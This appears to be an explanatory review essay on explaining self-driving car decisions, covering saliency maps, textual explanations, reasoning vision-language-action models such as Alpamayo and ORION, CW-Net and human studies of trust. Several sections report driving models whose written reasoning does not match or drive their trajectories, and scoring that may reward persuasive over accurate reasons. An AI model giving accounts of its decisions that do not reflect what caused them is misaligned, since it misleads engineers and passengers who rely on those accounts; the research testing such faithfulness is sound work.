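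The Uber crash shows how hard it can be to identify a cause from a log. Wan and colleagues note that the internal data show a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, but that alone doesn't show whether the prediction module was faulty or had received bad labels from perception. An investigator has to ask what would have happened with correct labels.

Wan's results suggest that tracing is possible despite feedback, at least in a simulator with a single fault. Modular design helps by giving engineers places to intervene, but they still have to run the experiments. After a crash on a real road, they would also have to reconstruct the true positions that a simulator provides automatically.

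### General Motors' hybrid

Some companies now combine readable modules with end-to-end learning. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) is General Motors' own account of its version. Agarwal, the company's director of onboard autonomy, argues that modular systems are easy to inspect but adapt poorly to new situations, while end-to-end networks improve with more data but are hard to inspect and validate.

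In the General Motors design, shared networks turn sensor data into embeddings, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. One part of the system decodes them into readable maps and tracked objects. The part that generates the trajectory receives both the readable outputs and the embeddings. Guardrails then apply rules about physics, drivable space and safety margins to the trajectory.

According to Agarwal, the readable outputs and guardrails make the car's behavior explainable to engineers and regulators and errors easier to attribute. The article reports no measurements to support this. The guardrails could provide faithful explanations when they change a trajectory, much like the safety filters. But the readable outputs may not explain the original trajectory, because information can also reach it through the embeddings. The car could slow down for a cyclist who is missing from the list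 of tracked objects, or the list could include a cyclist who had no effect on the trajectory.

General Motors could test this by deleting the cyclist from the readable list while leaving the embeddings unchanged. If the trajectory stayed the same, the list entry would not explain the braking. The company plans to use one system as the basis for products ranging from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, with different capabilities and sensors. An explanation that is accurate for one product may be wrong for another, so the company would have to repeat such tests for each.

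## What changes when one neural network does all the driving?

General Motors could run that test because its system still produces a readable list of tracked objects. A purely end-to-end network has no such list. It turns camera images into a trajectory, and everything in between consists of unlabeled numbers. When the car brakes for a cyclist, an engineer can't look up a BICYCLE entry, a stop point or a table of costs. Wan's tool for tracing faults would not work either, because the network has no separate modules whose output the tool could replace.

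The engineer can still see the inputs and output, and can rerun the network on altered inputs. Researchers have added pictures showing which parts of the input the network is sensitive to, sentences that imitate human explanations, and reasoning that the network generates as text before it plans. These are easier to read than the network itself, but they can be wrong about why the car braked.

### Maps of sensitivity

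A basic saliency map gives every pixel in the camera image a score:

*s*ᵢ = |∂*y* / ∂*x*ᵢ|

Here *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* and *y* is an output, such as the planned deceleration. Suppose brightening a pixel on the cyclist's jacket by one step changes the deceleration by 0.02 meters per second squared, and brightening a pixel of sky by the same step changes it by 0.0001. The jacket pixel scores 200 times higher and stands out on the map.

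The score measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a network brakes fully whenever an internal signal for "cyclist" exceeds 0.5, and the signal is now 0.99, slightly changing a pixel doesn't affect the braking. The cyclist's pixels therefore score close to zero, although the car would stop braking if the cyclist disappeared. The formula also drops the sign, so a bright region may have caused the braking or worked against it.

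Some driving networks compute an attention map as part of their calculation, assigning a weight to each region of the image and multiplying the region's features by that weight. A region with a weight of zero contributes nothing at that step, but even a high weight doesn't mean the region affects the output, because later layers may not use its features.

In the scrambling tests cited in *Vision-Language Cross-Attention*, many saliency maps hardly changed after scrambling erased what the network had learned. One likely reason is that photographs are full of edges, and a method that mostly traces edges will outline a cyclist regardless of what the network has learned. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on what the network learned and still miss the cause of a decision.

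Saliency maps are easy to read but give people little help predicting what the car will do. A passenger who sees a cyclist highlighted doesn't learn what the car would do for a motorcycle, or for a cyclist 10 meters farther away. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a study in which people found explanations more persuasive when they marked whole objects rather than pixels. That may help display designers, but Herman warned that people can prefer an inaccurate explanation.

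### Sentences learned from people

A written explanation can include a cause as well as a location. The best-known early attempt to generate such explanations is *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), which introduced BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with people's descriptions of what the car was doing and why. A controller network predicts acceleration and changes of course from the images, and a second network learns from the human explanations to turn the video into text.

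Kim and colleagues distinguish introspective textual explanations, which draw on the controller's internal processing, from rationalizations, which draw only on its output and so may be no more than plausible stories.

To produce introspective explanations, Kim and colleagues linked the two networks through their attention maps. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes both versions. With strong alignment, the text network has to use the controller's own map. With weak alignment, it makes its own map, but training penalizes differences between the two. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

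KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Suppose the controller puts 70% of its attention on the cyclist, 20% on the road and 10% on a parked van (*p*), while the text network splits its attention 20%, 20% and 60% among the same three (*q*). The penalty is 0.70. If the text network's split changes to 60%, 20% and 20%, the penalty falls to 0.04, and it is zero when the two attention maps match. The rationalizing version has no such penalty.

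Alignment controls which parts of the image the text network attends to, but not how it describes them. If the cyclist is on a crosswalk, the controller may be responding to the painted stripes under the wheels, but the sentence will still mention the cyclist, because a person would have. The attention map is also uncertain evidence, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the regions it marks "potentially influence" the output. The people who wrote the explanations were also explaining recorded driving, not the controller's decisions.

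Later datasets had further problems. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticizes explanations that only advise caution or cite causes such as "sunny weather". In some datasets, annotators had watched the whole clip and referred to events that happened after the driving decision they were explaining. A network trained on those explanations learns to give reasons that could not have caused the decision.

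These sentences are as readable as the dashboard message "I braked for a cyclist". A rationalization predicts the car's behavior only to the extent that the causes of the car's actions match the reasons people would give. An introspective explanation should predict it somewhat better, because it at least depends on regions that the controller weighted highly.

### Reasoning before the trajectory

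Since then, many researchers have built models that write the text before the decision is made. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in images and language, usually writes out its reasoning, and then produces a trajectory. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are prominent examples. Alpamayo-R1 writes a short "Chain of Causation" that connects a driving decision to its cause, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk."

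A separate component, the action expert, then produces 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart. In training, the software mixes a recorded action *a* with random noise *ε*:

*z* = (1 − *t*) · *ε* + *t* · *a*

The expert learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the action, for values of *t* between 0 and 1. While driving, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions step by step until it has a trajectory.

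The trajectory comes after the reasoning but doesn't have to depend on it. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), every layer of the action expert can draw on the language model's stored values for the images, the car's recent motion and the instructions, as well as for the reasoning. Information about the cyclist can therefore reach the trajectory without passing through the text. Training also scores the two outputs separately, comparing the text with a reference text and the action with a recorded action, so both can score well even if neither depends on the other. In some other models, the trajectory doesn't use the written reasoning at all. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) attributes this choice to speed, because long texts take too long to write in traffic.

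Reasoning seems to help these models drive. NVIDIA found that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that only produced trajectories. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance. Functional reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, since a network could learn useful things about traffic from being trained to produce explanations, even if the text it produces doesn't affect how it drives.

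### Driving without looking

Researchers can test whether the text depends on the images before they test the trajectory. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about 19,200 driving images, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* They tested vision-language models under 17 conditions, including clean images, damaged images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers without proper support from the images, according to the summary in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behavior, the correct answer was "Going Straight" about 78.6% of the time, so a model could get that score by always choosing it.

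DriveBench tests answers to questions, while Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested trajectories in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They built a training set of about 50,000 real driving situations, each with reasoning written by GPT-4.1 to explain the path the human driver went on to take. They then trained versions of the same vision-language model with different inputs removed. The last two rows in the table show the results of altering the images or text of the fully trained model during testing. The open-loop score compares the plan with the human's path, and the closed-loop score comes from letting the model drive in a simulation.

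| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, motion and navigation data | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Reasoning and images only | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Full version, with images from a contradictory scene | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| Full version, with a contradictory decision in its text | 92.4 | 92.2 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a byproduct and that the models plan mainly from the car's own recent motion. But the test is partly responsible for this result. Over the three seconds it covers, the model without images had a collision rate of 2.45%, against 2.15% for the full version. Since the model did nearly as well without images, the test rarely requires them, and the training data probably did little to teach the model to use them.

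Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and kept the images the same. The planned maneuver changed direction too. In every output they inspected from one model, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction while the trajectory went the other way, so a passenger who read the text would have predicted the wrong turn.

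The same paper also measured attention, but this evidence is weaker than Song and colleagues suggest. In the last layer, the planning step gave 27% of its attention to motion and navigation data and 19% to the reasoning, but in the early and middle layers, it gave more to the reasoning. More strikingly, the images got less than 3% throughout.

### Changing the text in existing models

Song and colleagues trained most of their models themselves, so their results may not apply to models that other groups have released. Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four released models. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most responsive, but deleting its text moved the end of its path only half a centimeter farther than a harmless paraphrase did, compared with about 2.1 meters for a false decision. The model apparently doesn't need the text to plan its usual path, but wrong text can still move it off that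 path.

The researchers also took the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, erased it from the camera frames along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared 425 such cases across three models. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as present, which is better than the DriveBench results might suggest. But the trajectory didn't always change with the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

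In *VLADriveBench* (2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues ran similar tests at Uber, but let the models drive in the CARLA simulator. One model was ORION, whose developers had written in *ORION* (2025) that its trajectories follow its reasoning, "demonstrating the surprising interpretability of our method". The results at first seem to support this claim. When ORION's text called for speeding up, slowing down or holding speed, the car's action was consistent with it 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation.

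They then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it while ORION was driving on an empty road. The text shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 meters. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 0.43 meters. Replacing the whole text with repetitions of the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect, to 0.85 meters. ORION's text therefore influences its driving, but not through its meaning. The text and the action probably agree because both depend on the same images.

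Alpamayo-1.5 gave the opposite result. Its text and action agreed less often, partly because the text kept calling for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl. But when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the model slowed down and traveled 20.1 meters less in 5.9 seconds. Inserting text about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 meters. On another empty road, the unaltered model got stuck in all four trials, and its text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. With inserted text calling for acceleration, it finished the route every time.

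So an engineer who checked only whether the text matched the action would have trusted the wrong model. The size of Alpamayo's response is less certain, because its developers trained it on real footage and the simulator's images were unfamiliar. Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to matter less on real roads, where the model can make better use of its cameras. In the one real scene they tested, Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory reasoning didn't change Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory.

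The text also had less influence when an obstacle was easy to see. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road and continuously inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the false text had no effect. If this pattern holds on real roads, the explanation that passengers can check most easily, such as "Stop for the car ahead", may have had little to do with the stop.

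When images are damaged, Alpamayo-R1's trajectory tends to shift more if its written explanation also changes. *Lost in Fog* (2026) applied eight kinds of disturbance to 1,996 driving clips and compared the model's outputs before and after. The trajectory moved by an average of 4.1 meters when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 meters when it changed. A changed explanation could therefore serve as a warning, even if the damaged image causes both changes separately, but it would miss some failures. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites tests in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, in some cases enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same.

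### Can training make the reasons count?

Developers can reply that these results reflect how the models learned, and that better training could make reasoning and action agree. NVIDIA already trains its Alpamayo-R1 model with this goal. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the training penalizes explanations that don't match the action, since a correct action with the wrong reason may be right only by accident. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and training favors those that earn higher rewards. NVIDIA reports that this improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%.

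Some evidence suggests that such training also makes the trajectory depend on the text. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times smaller in the released version of Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which the released R1 lacks. But they also say that the newer model has a stronger language model and more training data, while Manalu and colleagues say that the two models differ only in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The reward's contribution will remain unclear until someone compares the same model with and without it.

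Foutter and colleagues compared rewards by training from the same starting model. They trained a second network, Pinocchio, to check five links between the image, the reasoning and the trajectory, and used its output as part of the reward. They tested on about 20,000 driving situations from Germany.

| Reward | All five links consistent | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
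| Trajectory accuracy only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio's checks and accuracy | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Training for consistency worked and reduced accuracy only slightly, by about 15 centimeters, but almost 39% of the outputs still failed at least one check. The measurement is also somewhat circular, because Gemini, Google's AI model, produced the labels that Pinocchio learned from and then graded the results.

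In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and counted how often a model both detected the hazard and reacted because of it. The model trained with Pinocchio did so in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, which the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. These percentages amount to about five scenes compared with three, too few to establish a difference.

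Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every consistency check while computing its trajectory without using the text. In ORION, for example, the trajectory agrees with the text but does not depend on its meaning. Developers who want the text to affect the trajectory should therefore reward agreement and also measure how the trajectory changes when they change the text.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewards for agreement can make driving models worse at answering questions about causes. They compared four driving models with the general-purpose models that share their language components. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions about causes correctly, 33.7 percentage points below its general-purpose counterpart, while another driving model, OpenREAD, lost only 2.3 points. The researchers attribute the losses to rewards that tie reasoning to familiar trajectories.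 With only four pairs of models, this is a plausible guess, and the format of Alpamayo's answers may explain some of its loss, because answers that couldn't be parsed were counted as wrong.

Better examples might also help. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a dataset that Motional, a self-driving car company, released for this purpose, with about 105 hours of unusual driving situations from several US cities. It includes 57,000 moments, one every five seconds, with notes on the right decision and on what would change under other circumstances. Its reasoning benchmark includes questions about geometry, motion, driving decisions and these counterfactual cases. The counterfactual questions come closest to completeness in Gilpin's sense, because they concern situations that did not occur. But a model's correct answer about what a car should do in those situations doesn't establish what the model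 itself would do, so a developer would still have to change the scene and compare the model's trajectory with its answer.

Even if training succeeded in making the text control the car, a mistake in the text would become a driving mistake, as the pedestrian tests showed. Nguyen and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. Errors in ORION's text affect its driving less, but that text is useless as an explanation. The researchers suggest catching false statements before they reach the trajectory, or limiting how far the text can affect safety-critical decisions. The explanation would also have to include any such limit, because otherwise a reader would expect the car to do what the text says.

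### Models that write less

NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026. According to a Chinese-language news report (TMTPost, 2026), the model produces a trajectory along with a chain of reasoning, the car's intention and answers to questions about the scene, to help developers check its decisions.

Alpamayo 2 Edge, which followed in November, is small enough to run on a car's own computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a trajectory. A car moving at 10 meters per second travels less than 2 meters in that time. To reduce delay, the model generates written reasoning only when needed. It may produce none during routine driving, so an investigator might find no stated reason for what the car did in the seconds before the model detected a problem.

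NVIDIA also uses a scoring model, AlpaJudge, to select training examples and reward good reasoning. NVIDIA calibrated AlpaJudge to human judgments, which risks the problem Herman described, because people may favor reasons that match their own expectations. Training for high scores would then make the text more convincing without making it a better guide to the trajectory.

Other researchers remove the written reasoning. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which such reasoning made planning worse in some situations. Its model reasons in latent form, using lists of numbers instead of sentences, and training ties those numbers to the geometry and motion of the scene. This may well improve the driving, but passengers have nothing to read. Engineers also lose the simplest test of faithfulness, because there is no sentence in which to change "left" to "right".

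## Do explanations help people predict what the car will do?

Changing "left" to "right" in a model's written reasoning tests whether the words affect the driving. To find out whether the words help the reader, researchers can show people an explanation and ask what the car will do next. This tests both interpretability and completeness, since completeness in Gilpin's sense is about anticipating behavior. People can't use an explanation they don't understand, and a clear but inaccurate one leads them to wrong predictions.

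Suppose a car's only stopping module is Autoware's Road User Stop, which by default brakes for bicycles but not motorcycles. Passengers watch ten clips, five with a cyclist in the lane and five with a motorcyclist, and predict whether the car will brake in each.

| What the passengers have read | Likely correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, by guessing |
| The module's source code | 5, because they can't follow it and still have to guess |
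| "I braked for a cyclist" | 5, because they now expect braking in every clip |
| "I brake for pedestrians and bicycles but not for motorcycles" | 10 |

The source code and the dashboard sentence get the same score, but the code is too hard for most people to understand, whereas the sentence leaves out too much information. A tester could distinguish these problems by giving both explanations to a software engineer, who would predict the car's behavior well from the code but not from the sentence.

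### Why trust ratings are not enough

Many researchers ask people how they feel about the car instead of testing whether they can predict what it will do. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), for instance, people received either a lot or a little information about an automated car in two traffic scenarios, then answered questions about their confidence, comfort and trust.

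*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* quotes a definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. People who trust a car too much can pay less attention to the road. In the example with ten clips, passengers who read "I braked for a cyclist" might trust the car more, although they are no better at predicting what it will do. Passengers who learn about the motorcycles predict perfectly and have good reason to trust the car less.

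Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *When2Talk* (2026) reports that speech output can increase trust and make a car seem more human. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya et al., 2024) cites research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim et al., 2024) cites an earlier study in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. The paper also describes a simulator experiment in which safety improved most when the car told drivers both what it was doing and why, but drivers preferred to hear only why. This fits Herman's warning that user preferences reward persuasive explanations.

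*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used a more direct test. Participants watched an automated agent and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked any errors they found in it, and predicted again. With the paper's explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher than with two other kinds of explanation or none. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80% to 95% of the time. The explanations did about as well as ones written by human experts. The test covered only the agent's next action, but completeness also concerns situations the reader hasn't seen.

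### How CW-Net ties decisions to concepts

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional studied this question using a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They developed the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The work appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in September 2026.

CW-Net modifies a planner that Motional trained on 80 hours of human driving. For each decision, the planner generates 146 candidate trajectories. A neural network scores each by how closely it resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The original network outputs scores without explanations.

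Kenny and colleagues removed the network's last layer and put two new parts in its place. One is a classifier that rates the situation on eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The other turns those ratings into a score:

*r*ᵢ = *R*(*C*(*E*(*h*, *τ*ᵢ)))

Here *h* is the network's encoding of the scene, *τ*ᵢ is a candidate trajectory, and *E* combines the two. *C* is the concept classifier and *R* is the new scoring layer. The classifier learns from labeled driving scenes, and the scoring layer learns to choose the same trajectory as the original planner, while the rest of the network stays frozen. A dashboard in the car shows the concept ratings for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

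Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful because *R* receives only the concept ratings. Information can't bypass the concepts the way it can bypass the readable list of objects in General Motors' hybrid. This is an advantage over a sentence that a second network writes afterwards.

However, the guarantee is more limited than it seems. The ratings determine which candidate the planner chooses, but not which candidates it generates. The choice also depends on how the ratings of all 146 candidates compare, and the dashboard shows only the winner's. If "approaching stopped vehicle" were rated 90% for a trajectory that stops and 88% for one that keeps going, a driver who saw only the 90% wouldn't know why the planner chose to stop.

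The names of the concepts can also mislead. On scenes not used in training, the classifier had an average precision of 23%, meaning that less than a quarter of the concepts it reported were present. Precision was 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 10% for "close to another vehicle". The classifier detected most instances of these two concepts, with recall of 89% and 81%, but it also often reported them when they were absent.

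Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors are useful because they show that the planner confuses one kind of scene with another. That is true for an engineer who knows that "Approaching stopped vehicle" means the network is responding as it does to scenes with that label, whether or not there is a vehicle. A passenger would naturally take the phrase as a description of the road. The error rates may have improved since the preprint, which used up to 3 million labeled scenes. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the university's announcement of the *Nature* paper, gives a figure of 130 million.

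### The cost to driving

CW-Net hardly changed the driving. In simulations based on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, it matched the original planner to within about 1% on every measure. Both avoided at-fault collisions in 91% of lane-following scenarios. When the car started from a standstill, CW-Net avoided them in 80.7% of scenarios and the original planner in 80.3%.

These figures also show that the original planner was not very good, with at-fault collisions in almost a fifth of the scenarios that began from a standstill. Kenny and colleagues chose an experimental planner partly because it would do more surprising things that needed explaining. A better planner may depend on finer distinctions than ten concepts can express, so the same method could reduce its driving performance more.

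### Three surprises on a test track

The researchers then tested CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They describe three situations in which the driver misunderstood what the planner was doing.

In one test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high rating for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the rating fell and the car set off again. This test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the original planner drives and the concept classifier only runs alongside it. The explanation was therefore post-hoc, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this version may be less faithful.

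In another case, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, which the driver blamed for the stops. The displayed rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly beforehand, although the road ahead was empty. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place with nearly the same ratings. This rules out the cone as the cause and supports the explanation on the display, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers changed the scene and not the rating. They could test it more directly by forcing the rating to zero inside the network and checking whether the car kept going.

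In the cyclist test, the car stopped safely every time, but the rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low rating and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified, because the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

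The rating alone was weak evidence of this, because the classifier had been wrong about cyclists in 79% of held-out scenes. The display also described only the planner. A driver who took it to mean that the car would not stop for the cyclist would have been wrong every time, even though they correctly sensed a problem. An accurate explanation of one module can improve someone's judgment of the danger without helping them predict what the whole car will do.

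### What the online participants judged

The three incidents involved only one professional driver, so Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 US residents to see how other people would respond. Everyone watched videos of the incidents. One group read CW-Net's explanation of each, and the other read that "the car learned to drive from human expert demonstrations". Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

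The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. When each case was measured separately, the difference was largest for the cyclist (1.39 standard deviations) and smallest for the parked vehicles (0.83).

But the participants did not predict anything. For example, they rated the claim that the car had stopped for a cone just after reading that it had detected a stopped vehicle. The result shows that people believed the explanation, and they might have believed a false one just as readily. The control group's sentence gave no specific cause, so the study can't separate the effect of giving the correct cause from the effect of giving any cause.

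A case in the preprint's methods section strengthens this doubt. Participants also watched a fourth video, in which the car braked for no visible reason and the explanation was again "approaching stopped vehicle". Further analysis showed that this explanation was wrong, because the fault lay in the part of the planner that generates candidates. The researchers left this video out of their results, but they report that it also showed a statistically significant difference in favor of the group with explanations, so an incorrect explanation scored as a success.

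The *Nature* version may have better evidence. MIT AeroAstro describes online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas and reports that the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the car's behavior. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, the questions they answered or the size of the improvement. The preprint's summary also mentions better prediction, so the announcement's wording alone is little reason to think the *Nature* version's evidence is better. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, adds that the test car collected data on public roads around Las Vegas as well as on the private track.

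### Accuracy and coverage, varied separately

CW-Net's online study compared an explanation with almost no explanation. To learn which qualities of an explanation matter, researchers have to vary them one at a time. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used a music recommender to do this for two qualities, which they call soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). Their soundness is close to Gilpin's completeness, and their completeness is coverage.

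The software chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. The most accurate explanations showed a sample of the real trees. Less accurate ones used a fitted proxy model, either a single tree or a tree with only one question. The researchers varied coverage by including or omitting a flow chart of the whole process, the software's confidence in each song, and some of the listeners whose tastes it had used. Each of the 17 participants received one combination, listened to up to eight songs, and said why they thought the software had picked those songs. The researchers scored these statements together with questionnaire answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

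| Accuracy | Coverage | How well participants understood the software |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Low | High | Second-best average |

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that an explanation's coverage mattered more than its accuracy, though they had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. People given accurate but narrow explanations concentrated on the complicated trees and missed the overall process. The two groups given high-accuracy explanations also expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person compared with 3.3).

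Participants' trust in the explanations did not match how well they understood the software. Those given inaccurate but broad explanations understood the software second best, yet three of them gave the lowest trust ratings. Those given accurate but narrow explanations trusted them more but understood the software poorly. Unexpectedly, people given broad explanations also felt they got more benefit for their effort, even though they had more to read.

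With only four or five people per group, chance could account for much of this. The scoring also favored high coverage, because people who had seen the flow chart could repeat it. Participants had up to two hours with paper sheets and a researcher asking questions, whereas a passenger may have a few seconds. The experiment is better evidence about engineers, who can study an explanation at length, than about passengers.

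### Detail that exposes mistakes

A more specific explanation can also reveal that the software has misidentified something. Omeiza and colleagues tested whether passengers want to know about such errors. In a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset, 39 people each took three automated drives of about four minutes. On one drive, the spoken explanations were vague, calling any traffic light a "traffic sign", any pedestrian a "road user" and any cyclist a "vehicle". On the other two, the explanations named exactly what the car had detected, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. The car drove correctly on all three drives.

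After each drive, people rated their feelings on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

When nearly all the specific explanations were right, people felt about as safe and as anxious as they did with vague ones. When half were wrong, people felt significantly more anxious than on either of the other drives and significantly less safe than on the drive with few errors. They also wanted to take over significantly more than they did with vague explanations. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also led to lower feelings of safety, but the difference from the accurate specific ones was 0.04 points and not significant.

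The study also can't fully separate the effects of detail and error, because it had no drives on which vague explanations came with a known number of detection errors. It didn't ask people to predict what the car would do, which the extra detail might have made easier. For example, a passenger can expect the car to move on green if told that it stopped for a red light, but not if told only that it stopped for a "traffic sign".

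The anxiety is hard to interpret as a failure of transparency. Omeiza and colleagues designed the mistakes to have no effect on the driving, but the passengers could not have known this, and some anxiety would be justified in a real car that misidentified half of the things it named. One participant reported wanting to look at the surroundings but feeling obliged to check that the car was making the right decisions, which is tiring but reasonable when a car keeps making mistakes.

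### Wrong reasons for good driving

Kaufman and colleagues tested explanation errors on a larger group of 232 people, who watched short simulated drives online. Each drive had three versions with identical driving. In one version, the car explained correctly, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In another, it named the correct action but wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. In the third, both the action and the reason were wrong, and the car said it was merging right. Everyone saw nine drives in all three versions and rated each on a scale from 0 to 10. They also chose whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control.

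| Explanation | Satisfaction with explanation | Confidence in the driving | Comfort relying on the car | Chose to rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.38 | 5.16 | 4.59 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.13 | 3.68 | 3.48 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.20 | 2.84 | 2.71 | 16% |

All the differences between versions were highly significant. Satisfaction and confidence each fell by almost half a point more when the error would have caused a crash if the car had acted on it. People's general trust in self-driving cars didn't change over the session, but afterwards they felt they understood the reasons for such cars' decisions less well.

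Wrong explanations lowered participants' confidence in the driving even though the driving was the same, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. This loss of confidence can be sensible. If the explanation comes from the software that drives, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is evidence of a perception problem that could matter on another day. The mistake may reveal nothing about the driving if a separate network writes the explanations. The participants had no information about which kind of system they were watching.

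The effects are probably larger than they would be on a real trip, because two-thirds of the explanations contained errors and seeing the same drive three times made the differences obvious. The participants were also young, averaging 23.6 years old, and about three-quarters were women. Every version included an explanation, so the study can't show whether correct explanations helped at all.

It also leaves out the errors that matter most for completeness. Participants could see the pedestrian and notice the mistake, but they could not have checked a plausible false reason, such as braking "for a cyclist" when the network had responded to a shadow. Their trust would probably stay high, but they would wrongly predict how the car would respond to the next shadow.

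### Who benefits from more detail?

In the driving studies, explanations most clearly helped people who could act on what they learned. CW-Net's safety driver lowered the speed at which the car approached the cyclist, and the false "stopped vehicle" reading gave engineers a specific fault to look for. The explanations didn't need to be reassuring to help, but the driver and engineers needed enough technical knowledge to treat a strange reading as a sign of a problem with the planner rather than an accurate description of the road.

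Passengers in a driverless car usually can't intervene. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* suggests that transparency may serve their comfort and trust more than their safety. This fits Omeiza's results, in which passengers felt about as safe with detailed, nearly accurate explanations as with vague ones. Neither Omeiza nor Kaufman tested what people could predict, so passengers may still have learned something from the detail.

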